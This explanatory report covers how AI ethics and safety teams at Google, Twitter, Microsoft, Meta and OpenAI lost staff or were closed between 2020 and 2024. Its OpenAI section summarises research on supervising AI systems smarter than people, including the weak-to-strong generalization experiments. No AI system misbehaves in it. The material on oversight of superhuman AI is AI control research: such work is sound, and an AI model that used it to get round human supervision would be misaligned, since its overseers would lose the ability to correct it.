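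It remains unclear who at Google decided to block the paper, or why. Some colleagues thought the company was protecting a profitable technology. Others suspected that rival responsible AI groups felt the team was intruding on their territory, or that managers had tired of Gebru's two years of complaints about racism and sexism. These explanations can all be partly true, so the case doesn't clearly show what happens when a company suppresses a finding.

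### Mitchell's dismissal and the reorganisation

Two weeks after Gebru's exit, the remaining team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding an apology and Gebru's reinstatement. Mitchell, now the team's only leader, wrote a script to search her work email for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg that she had been forwarding her emails with Gebru to private accounts. Both sides accept that she moved material out of Google's systems, but they disagree about how sensitive it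 was and whether her reasons justified it.

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI groups under Marian Croak, a vice president known for her work on internet telephony. Google said at the time that her new organisation combined ten teams and later reported "dozens", while one of the organisation's managers put the number at five or six. On the 19th Dean also announced the end of an inquiry into Gebru's exit. He apologised for how Google had handled it, but the company would not release the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) listed the changes that followed, including more staff for employee retention and new procedures for sensitive departures.

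### Who left and where they went

The table covers the four team members whose departures are public, as well as their manager.

| Person | Role | Left Google | How | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Co-leader | December 2020 | Disputed | Founded the DAIR institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Co-leader | February 2021 | Dismissal | Hugging Face |
| Samy Bengio | The team's manager | April 2021 | Resignation | Apple |
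| Alex Hanna | Senior research scientist | February 2022 | Resignation | DAIR |
| Dylan Baker | Software engineer | February 2022 | Resignation | DAIR |

The four members in the table made up at least a third of a team of about twelve, and all left within fifteen months. The share who left may be higher, since Bloomberg reported in 2021 that other researchers were interviewing for jobs elsewhere. None of the four went to a university. DAIR, the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is an independent organisation that Gebru started in December 2021. Hugging Face is a company that hosts openly shared AI models.

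Hanna and Baker followed their former leader to her new employer, which is one way departures from a close team come in groups. They probably had few options. Simonite reported that AI ethics jobs outside large companies were scarce and paid much less, especially for people without a doctorate in computer science.

David Baker, a director outside the team who had worked at Google for 16 years, publicly resigned over Gebru's treatment. Bengio, who had managed hundreds of researchers, including the Ethical AI team, also left. Many of the team saw him as an ally. In his departure email, he said he was leaving to pursue other opportunities, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). It is reasonable to suspect that his departure was connected with the dispute, though nobody has shown that it was.

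### Review of sensitive papers

Google had tightened its control over research before the dispute. From about June 2020, it required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on dozens of "sensitive topics", including bias in Google's own services. Business Recorder's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), a Reuters story, described at least three papers that reviewers had asked authors to soften. In a draft about recommendation systems, which choose what YouTube users see next, researchers had warned that the systems could spread disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, they wrote that such systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the same review.

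Another of the three papers showed that language models can reveal personal information from their training data. Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had removed references to Google's technology. Google replied that it did not object to the topic and had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. Both explanations could account for some of the edits, but correcting legal terms does not easily explain the replacement of "dangers".

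After the exits, Google promised clearer rules. Managers told staff that a questionnaire would sort projects by risk by the middle of 2021 and that most papers would need no extra checks. At the same time, Dean gave lawyers a permanent role in decisions on sensitive research. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google reported that it had made the review process more consistent and transparent. But in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Hanna called the process "arbitrary" and said that a paper's reception depended heavily on which reviewer it got. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process, although it had publicly reported improving it. The evidence does not show that researchers became freer to criticise Google's products.

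The team's work slowed. Hanna described the team as in a "holding pattern" in spring 2021, without a leader. Gebru's exit interrupted the pedestrian study. Researchers later resumed it, but Waymo kept the right to decide whether they could publish the results.

Google blocked the Stochastic Parrots paper and lost two of its authors, but the paper still came out in March 2021. It appeared under four names, none listed with Google as an employer. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, who said the company had ordered her to remove her name. Three other Google authors were not named. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), an event about the paper, drew about 3,300 people.

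### The value of being believed

When an ethics researcher finds that a product is fair, the finding helps the company only if outsiders trust it. They have less reason to trust it once they know that the company edits unwelcome results, so the finding can quickly lose its value.

Suppose an ethics team studies 100 systems, of which 50 are biased. The team detects the bias in 40 of them, misses it in 10 and never raises a false alarm. If it publishes everything it finds, 60 systems get a clean report and 10 of those are biased, so a reader can be about 83% confident that a system with a clean report is fair. Now suppose managers turn a share s of the 40 critical reports into clean ones. The chance that a system with a clean report is biased becomes

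(10 + 40s) / (60 + 40s).

If managers change half of the critical reports, this chance rises from 17% to 37.5%. If they change all of them, it is 50%, and readers learn nothing from the report. Outsiders cannot observe s, the share of critical reports that managers change, so they must guess it from the cases they hear about. One well-known case of interference can therefore lower their trust in every report from the company, including the many that managers did not change.

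Some outside researchers reacted this way. One wrote in *On Google and Intellectual Freedom* that they no longer knew how to interpret work from Google's researchers. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, applied for Google funding in December 2020 because he considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what company researchers could do. He later turned down the $60,000 grant in protest at the team's treatment. VentureBeat reported in *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) that some computer scientists had refused to review Google's papers. The fairness conference that accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper dropped Google as a sponsor. In May 2021 Dean acknowledged a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

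The dispute also made it harder to hire replacements. Job candidates turned down interviews, according to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021), though there is no public count. Three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, ended their sponsorship arrangements with Google. They may have objected to how Google treated Gebru as a Black woman as much as to how it treated her research, so some of the damage may not have come from lost trust in Google's findings.

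Blocking a paper also makes an ethics job less attractive to the researchers who remain. Members of Gebru's team used publication to influence products, so the work was worth less to them once they lost control over what they published. In 2021, nine months before leaving, team member Dylan Baker told Tech Brew that Google could not keep its credibility in ethical AI while its executives blocked or fired people they saw as a threat.

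### Google's reply

Google answered that the team had been part of a much larger effort. A spokesman told Bloomberg that hundreds of people worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in the previous year. In May 2021 Croak announced plans to double her organisation to 200 researchers and increase its budget. *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021) reported that the company wanted to strengthen a group whose credibility had suffered from research disputes and departures. On these numbers, the dozen people on the Ethical AI team had made up roughly an eighth of Croak's researchers, so losing several of them would have reduced Google's total output very little.

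Google continued to work on the subject. Its 2021 report lists research on the environmental impact of large models, one of the topics in the disputed paper. According to the report, senior executives also decided that Google should not launch any large language model without a full ethics review. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Croak's organisation, said the merger had brought clearer leadership and made it easier to produce model cards automatically. Some responsible AI researchers outside Gebru's team told Bloomberg they were more optimistic about their own prospects at the company.

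It is less certain whether the work grew as promised. A year after the announcement, Google would not give Tech Brew staff or funding figures, and Hanna, who had left the company by then, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the responsible AI group, said product divisions did not have to ask the group for an ethics review. YouTube and some other teams asked for one voluntarily, but elsewhere his colleagues had to argue that ethics would make a product better. Ethics staff at other companies described much the same to Ahlawat and colleagues.

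Google's reply is therefore convincing about the quantity of its research but does not address the loss of independence. A company can replace a dozen researchers and publish more papers than before while losing the people most willing to criticise its main products. Before outsiders can rely on the company's other research, they need to know how many critical findings reached the public unchanged, and the number of papers does not show this. The damage to Google's reputation also seems to have had little effect on its commercial plans. In the month that Dean acknowledged the damage, the company announced that large language models would play a bigger part in search and in its voice assistant.

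### The work in 2025 and 2026

In April 2024 Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people who build the models. Google DeepMind was still recruiting for such work in 2026. But the ethics reviews described in its job advertisement go to an internal council, so outsiders cannot check the findings. The company also tightened its publication rules in 2025.

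According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, Dean publicly defended the decision to block the paper and is now Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, its main family of AI models.

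## Ethics teams cut at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, 2022 to 2023

Google kept its Ethical AI team after losing both of the team's leaders, but Twitter, Microsoft and Meta closed or broke up whole ethics teams between September 2022 and November 2023. *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023) described how public scrutiny after the 2016 US presidential election led large technology companies to hire staff to work on misinformation and extremism, and led some to form ethical AI teams. By late 2022 the same companies were cutting tens of thousands of jobs, and managers had to decide whether to keep paying for this work.

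### What each company closed

Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022. On 3 November, as mass layoffs began, the company dismissed nearly all of its Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. Gizmodo (2022) found about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, and one of them wrote that Twitter had kept only one person. The team had begun in 2021 to check Twitter's algorithms for bias and other harm, and it had deliberately recruited well-known critics of big technology companies. Twitter stopped using its photo-cropping software after the team's researchers found evidence of racial bias in it. The team also ran a public contest to find bias in Twitter's algorithms.

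Musk said there was no choice when the company was losing more than $4 million a day, The Quint reported. That may explain why Twitter cut about half of its 7,500 staff, but not why it cut this team, since ten people costing $400,000 each would have cost about as much in a year as Twitter was losing in a day. The cuts ended research on which posts the algorithms amplified and on political bias in the platform. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that the Twitter team had expected Musk to close it and rushed out months of research before he took over. Twitter did not reply when Gizmodo asked whether the work would continue.

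Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had lost most of its members before the layoffs of March 2023. It had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with seven. Some former members had moved to product teams. A vice president assured the remaining staff that their jobs were safe, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. On 6 March 2023 they learned on a video call that they were being laid off, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023).

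Microsoft said other people now did this work. In a statement printed in Futurism's *Ethics Smethics*, the company said it had spent six years adding people, both on product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, who were accountable for applying its AI principles. It told Bove that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics. But the Office mainly writes principles and policies. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the story, reported that current and former staff said nobody was left whose main job was to connect those principles to product design. A former employee quoted by Gizmodo Australia said product staff would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The laid-off team had shown them how to apply the principles and had written rules where none existed.

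In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who had advised product groups across the company. Meta said it could make better use of the money in teams devoted to specific issues, according to People Matters. Fortune (2022) reported that most of the staff would get other roles but that Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. Six months later, Meta told Bove that most were still at the company and working directly with product teams.

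Meta's Responsible AI team was separate and worked specifically on AI systems. Meta began moving the team's members into product groups in 2022 and disbanded the rest of the team in November 2023. Most of those still on the team joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it remained committed to responsible AI.

| Team | Size before | What happened to the staff | Company's reason | Where the work went |
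|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | At least seven | Dismissed, except one | Heavy losses | No successor announced |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, seven by late 2022 | Some transfers, then dismissal of the last seven | Other staff now accountable for AI principles | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Mostly transfers | Better use of money in specialised teams | Product teams |
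| Meta, Responsible AI | Unclear | Transfers | Closer work with product groups | Generative AI and infrastructure groups |

Microsoft and Meta had a reasonable argument for moving ethics staff into product teams, where they hear about plans earlier and can influence a design while it is still easy to change. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that ethics staff at several companies said their advice worked best at that stage. But an ethicist on a product team usually reports to someone whose success depends on launching the product. A central team can object without contradicting its own manager, and it is more likely to notice the same fault in several products. Transferring ethics staff therefore preserves more of their work than dismissing them, but probably leaves them less independent than they would be on a central team.

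### Why ethics teams are easy to cut

An ethics team earns no revenue directly. Its benefit is harm that does not happen, so a company can value the team only by guessing what would have gone wrong without it. Suppose a team of 30 costs $9 million a year. Without the team, the company has a 10% chance each year of a scandal that would cost it $200 million in fines and lost customers. With the team, the chance is 5%. The expected saving is

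(0.10 − 0.05) × $200 million = $10 million a year,

so the team is worth slightly more than it costs. If the same scandal would also cost users and the public $200 million, the team's full benefit is $20 million a year, but the company gains only half of it.

Even a team this useful would struggle to prove its worth. The chance of ten years without a scandal is about 60% with the team and 35% without it, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the team works. An engineer who improves an advertising system, by contrast, may show higher sales within weeks. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to prove the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing down its product. He never saw evidence strong enough to prove this.

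When money is short, managers usually demand a higher return on what they spend. In the example, each dollar spent on the ethics team saves $1.11. If the company starts to require $1.50, it will close the team, even though the team is as useful as before. A machine learning researcher who costs $1 million and should bring in $3 million easily meets the new standard, and may get a raise if a rival makes an offer. A company can therefore raise machine learning researchers' pay and cut its ethics team in the same year without contradicting itself.

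Competition over AI products makes an ethics team more expensive, because the team sometimes delays launches. Suppose a team gains the company $1 million a year before counting delays, and its objections delay products by two weeks a year. If each week of delay costs $100,000, the company still gains $800,000. If a rival is close behind and each week costs $2 million, the company loses $3 million. Microsoft may have made a calculation like this. On a leaked recording that Bove describes, executives told the ethics team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing the whole company to put OpenAI's models into its products as fast as possible.

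Other teams also did work with distant or uncertain benefits. In November 2022 Meta also cut Probability, a 50-person machine learning research team, including 17 people working on AI for chip design and compilers, VentureBeat reported. Most of the team probably had skills that other technology companies wanted. The closures therefore don't show that companies singled out ethics, and how closely a team's work was tied to revenue may have mattered more. But Microsoft dismissed everyone left in Ethics and Society while cutting only about 5% of its workforce, so it must have chosen to end that team rather than reduce every team equally.

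### A weaker bargaining position

Many ethics specialists also have less bargaining power than machine learning researchers because fewer employers compete for them. Suppose an employer and an employee agree on a salary halfway between what she is worth to the company and what she could earn elsewhere. A machine learning researcher worth $600,000 a year, with an outside offer of $500,000, earns $550,000. An ethics specialist worth the same amount earns $400,000 if her best alternative pays $200,000.

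The lower salary may not protect the ethics specialist, even though she gives the company more value for each dollar of pay, because managers also consider what happens after a dismissal. The machine learning researcher may soon work for a competitor and would be expensive to hire back. The ethics specialist is less likely to strengthen a competitor, and the company may expect to find similar people easily if it wants them later.

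Her other job options also get worse when several companies cut ethics jobs at once. Bove, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon had laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service, and that Google had cut some responsible AI jobs. Google said the claims about its teams were inaccurate.

The backgrounds of ethics staff suggest that many of them are in this position. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Ten had studied social science, eight computer science, seven law and policy, and one economics. The study did not record pay or competing offers, so it cannot show how much bargaining power each group had. The computer scientists may have had excellent alternatives, and a technology lawyer may do well outside AI. The argument applies best to people who have specialised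 knowledge of AI's social effects but lack the qualifications that other well-paid jobs require.

### Lack of authority and personal risk

Ethics staff also leave by choice, and interviews help explain why. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. They recruited through contacts and referrals, and excluded people who did only research because they wanted participants whose work affected products. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, later led the ethics team that Twitter closed.

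Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. Several said they had trouble getting credit for this work in performance reviews, where companies mostly looked for revenue. Some volunteers risked their careers by investigating possible bias in products that were about to launch. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had done this.

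A few participants described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. The paper does not give their number or their reasons. At an ordinary exit rate of 10% a year, two or three of the 26 participants would have left in that time, so these departures alone are not evidence that responsible AI work makes people leave.

Ali and colleagues describe the pressures more clearly. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, all from companies with at least 6,000 employees. All but one of the interviewees had a postgraduate degree, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many of the others they contacted refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed some of the people with the most to lose.

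Most described colleagues as friendly to their work in principle, but the ethics workers could not make product teams follow their advice. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the team against a product launch. Others relied on personal diplomacy. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers, "I'm here to help you make a better product."

That approach depends on personal relationships, and reorganisations kept breaking them. The intern who could not prove the cost of harm had three managers in three months. Some product managers did not know that an ethics team existed. Ali and colleagues asked ten at large technology companies, and only one of the six who answered had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

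Ethics workers who lack authority face a personal risk when they find something serious. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, had started his previous employer's AI ethics work. He realised that if a problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to see it and might have to become a whistleblower. "I realized there were really no protections in place for me," he said. He left because the company had made him responsible for preventing harm without giving him the power to do so, not because he had been fired or had a better offer.

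People who would earn much less elsewhere risk more by objecting. Suppose that raising a serious objection carries a 10% chance of losing one's job. An ethicist who earns $250,000 and could earn $120,000 elsewhere faces an expected loss of $13,000 for every year she would otherwise have stayed. A machine learning researcher who could quickly find another job at the same pay loses almost nothing. People whose job is to object may therefore stand to lose more money by doing so than their technical colleagues. Some will leave before they have to decide whether to object, and others will keep quiet because they can't afford to leave.

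Several interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced the greatest risk. A Black woman who had worked at several companies said her experience of discrimination made her feel obliged to speak up, and that some of the hostile responses reminded her of racist internet forums. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru's exit from Google as a warning. The interviews cannot show how much more often such staff suffer retaliation, but fear of it may be enough to make people leave or stay silent.

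### Understaffing and burnout

The two interview studies are small, but Deng and colleagues found the same problems in their 2026 review of 161 studies, which repeatedly reported severe understaffing in responsible AI. Designers, policy specialists and people who work with users were especially scarce, and their jobs were often insecure. Companies tended to assign software engineers and data scientists to model development first, which left ethics staff short of technical help as well.

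Understaffing leads to burnout because ethics staff take on work outside their roles to keep projects going. They also have to fit their tests into product teams' schedules, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Many participants were frustrated that they could not do the work to their own standard. In some studies, participants said that colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose better-resourced work, so a company can lose ethics staff even if no one resigns.

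The review is better evidence that these problems are common than of how many people leave because of them. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss responsible AI may also be unusually committed to it or unusually unhappy with their employers. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which could make them less critical of industry, though they report much that is critical of it.

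### Whether procedures can replace people

Deng and colleagues nevertheless found that companies have made this work more formal since about 2023. Earlier studies often described employees finding bias by accident or testing for it on their own initiative. More recent ones describe internal audits, and managers now judge some employees partly on documentation. The change is incomplete, but some of the work now depends less on volunteers and personal favours.

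Written procedures also help when people leave. A new employee can read why the company changed a model two years earlier, and a compulsory review still happens after a reorganisation. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive projects to a committee. They mostly liked this system because it caught products that nobody would otherwise have brought to them.

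Procedures still need people who can recognise a problem and managers who will act on it. The share of harmful faults that a company fixes is roughly

f × r × a,

where f is the share of faulty products that reach a reviewer, r is the share of faults in those products that the reviewer recognises, and a is the share of recognised faults that managers agree to fix. Suppose an expert with no formal process sees 30% of the faulty products and recognises 80% of the faults, and managers fix half of those. The company fixes 12% of all the faults. A compulsory review that brings 90% of the products to the same expert raises this to 36%. If the company then dismisses the expert and gives the checklist to product staff who recognise only 20% of the faults, it fixes 9%, fewer than when the expert worked without any procedure.

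The figures are invented, but more than 120 of the studies in the review reported that people doing responsible AI work often lacked the necessary knowledge or training. In one, many participants ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what the measures meant. In another, some tried to make a model fair just by removing people's sex from the data, which can leave the bias in place because other information may reveal it. Requiring a test in a written procedure therefore doesn't ensure that the person running it understands the result.

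The remaining term in the formula, a, depends on authority. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups recommended giving employees and committees the power to stop an AI system, without anyone being able to overrule them. Deng and colleagues found that review boards with this kind of role are still rare, and that many lack clear authority or resources. Without such authority, staff can complete every form and the product can still launch unchanged. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts reviews and paperwork without changing what it does. They cite research on American anti-discrimination law that found courts sometimes accepted such procedures as evidence of good conduct even when little had changed.

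Procedures are most likely to replace people in routine work, such as running a known test on each new version of a model. They are less useful for a new kind of product, when someone has to decide what might go wrong and write the first rules, as Microsoft's Ethics and Society team did. Once such a team has written rules that product teams can follow, the company needs it less for existing products and may close it before the next product needs new rules.

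## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its exit agreements, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, four months after Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, OpenAI announced a new safety team, Superalignment. It closed the team ten months later, after both leaders had resigned. OpenAI had promised a specific amount of support for this work, so reporters could later ask whether it had kept the promise. The resignations also drew attention to the contracts that had discouraged former staff from criticising OpenAI.

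### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people. Existing methods rely on human supervision, which fails once people can no longer tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, test whether it was trustworthy, and then run it on a vast scale to work out how to control smarter systems. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years.

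OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) includes a post in which Leike wrote that most of the earlier alignment team joined them.

The company also dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. In a 2026 New Yorker article, which thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that this was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Divided among about 25 people over four years, $1 billion comes to $10 million per person a year, many times the salaries that OpenAI advertises. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". It made the work more valuable to the researchers, and OpenAI didn't have to spend anything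 on it until someone asked for the chips.

### The first results

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a system smarter than themselves, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the smarter system. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. They then checked whether the large model merely copied the mistakes or did better than its supervisor. Their measure was

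share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a score on the task and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, plain training recovered about a quarter of the gap. A method that favored the student's own confident answers over the supervisor's labels raised this to nearly 80%. On the data about which answers people prefer, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, plain training recovered only about 10%. The paper was a promising start on the problem but did not solve it. At least seven of its twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024.

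### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. One of the six said this had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

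Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz that the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Some of these sources may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

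It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined how to measure it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. The team reportedly received 1% to 2%, less than half of even 5% a year. The promised and received percentages also refer to different totals, since the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023 and the company kept growing. But if OpenAI's compute had doubled by the time of the estimate, 2% of the new total would still be only 4% of the old one. Under the third interpretation, OpenAI would have had until July 2027 to provide most of the compute, but it closed the team long before then.

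In July 2024, Senator Schatz's office and four other senators asked OpenAI about its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research. OpenAI said it would keep the promise, giving the resources "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

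The original announcement partly supports this answer. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it had not clearly promised all of the compute to Superalignment. It did, however, dedicate the compute to aligning superintelligence, and it described safety work on current models like ChatGPT as separate. If the 20% now includes testing and safeguards for current products, OpenAI has made the promise much easier to keep.

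The company's managers may not have believed in the commitment either. Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. That is hard to reconcile with the letter to the senators. On this evidence, OpenAI almost certainly did not give the team what its members had reasonably expected, although the wording leaves the company a technical defence.

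### The resignations of May 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within days. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing and left the board. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never returned to work and no longer directed the team. They also said he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

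Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. That Friday Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reported. He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other posts in the company.

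Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said the team's access got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, which would mean the team suffered partly because its leader had lost a boardroom fight. One said the team had been short from the start. In that case, Leike worked for most of a year without the resources he had expected, and losing Sutskever's protection may only have ended any hope of getting them. The value of the work fell in both accounts, and there is no sign that a better-paid offer prompted either resignation.

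OpenAI presented the closure as a better way to organise the work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI needed, among other things, a "very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Microsoft and Meta had made a similar case for moving ethics staff into product teams. At OpenAI, the closure also left researchers without a leader whose job was to request compute for them.

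### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. That August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. He said only about 16 were left and described "people sort of individually giving up" over the year.

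If all 14 left in the first eight months of 2024, the yearly exit rate was

1 − (16/30)^(12/8),

or about 61%. At an exit rate of 20% a year, a group of 30 would have lost about four people in that time.

This estimate comes from one former employee, who was already a public critic of the company. He had left four months earlier, so he must have relied partly on what friends and former colleagues told him. Goldman named ten of the people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. In a statement to her, OpenAI praised its safety record but gave no competing figure.

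The starting number is probably the weakest part of Kokotajlo's count. Superalignment alone still had about 25 people after its leaders resigned, and OpenAI had safety researchers on other teams too. Kokotajlo may have counted only those who worked on the long-term risks of AGI. If a broader definition gives 45 people and the same 14 left, the loss falls from 47% to 31%, which is still heavy for eight months. But people he had not counted could also have left, and he did not say how many new safety researchers OpenAI had hired. His count is good evidence that an unusual number of people left one group, but it is not a reliable measure of how many people at OpenAI still worked on safety at the end of those eight months.

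He also could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that most shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks. In October, Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, also resigned, and OpenAI closed that team too.

### Research lost and research moved

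When a safety researcher leaves for a rival and continues the same project, their former employer loses the research, but the field's progress may be delayed by only a few months. The table shows what some of the people who left in 2024 did next.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Next work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Anthropic, on much the same research |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, took over alignment research after Leike | Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines Lab |
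| Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato | Safety research | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | Co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance research | Institute for Law & AI, a research institute |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment research | Founded an investment fund |

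At least six of the ten people Goldman named went to Anthropic. Leike is the clearest example of a researcher whose work moved with him. He announced that his new team would study scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, all of which had been part of the Superalignment plan. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) called Leike's new role almost identical to his old one and suggested that a company's safety record was becoming a way to attract staff.

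Other cases are less clear. Sutskever's company said it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence, so outsiders have little to judge. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe kept working on AI risks, but outside the companies that build AI. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. He left safety research for finance, though he had also published a long essay on the risks of superintelligence.

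Even when researchers continue their research at another company, some of the work they did at OpenAI may stop. Someone at Anthropic cannot examine OpenAI's unreleased models, argue against a launch or warn OpenAI's managers that a test is too weak. The field may learn as much as before, because the new employer has its own models to study, but OpenAI, one of the leading companies, may supervise itself less well.

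A count of papers would not have shown this at first. In June 2024 OpenAI published research on finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4, and on a model that points out errors in computer code. Leike was an author of both, although he had already left. Research takes months to appear, so output can look healthy for some time after the people responsible have gone.

The more seriously people take the risks of AGI, the more reason they have to worry about the departures. Goldman cited several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought fears of AGI were overhyped. She also noted that people working on AGI safety had produced some of the best methods for keeping today's models from giving dangerous or abusive answers. Losing those people could matter even to a company that doesn't expect superintelligence.

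### What a group loses when its leader goes

Resignations are poor evidence of what a leader contributes. Leaders often resign because a group is already in trouble, as Leike did, so a later decline might have happened anyway. Economists have avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths, which do not usually result from problems at work.

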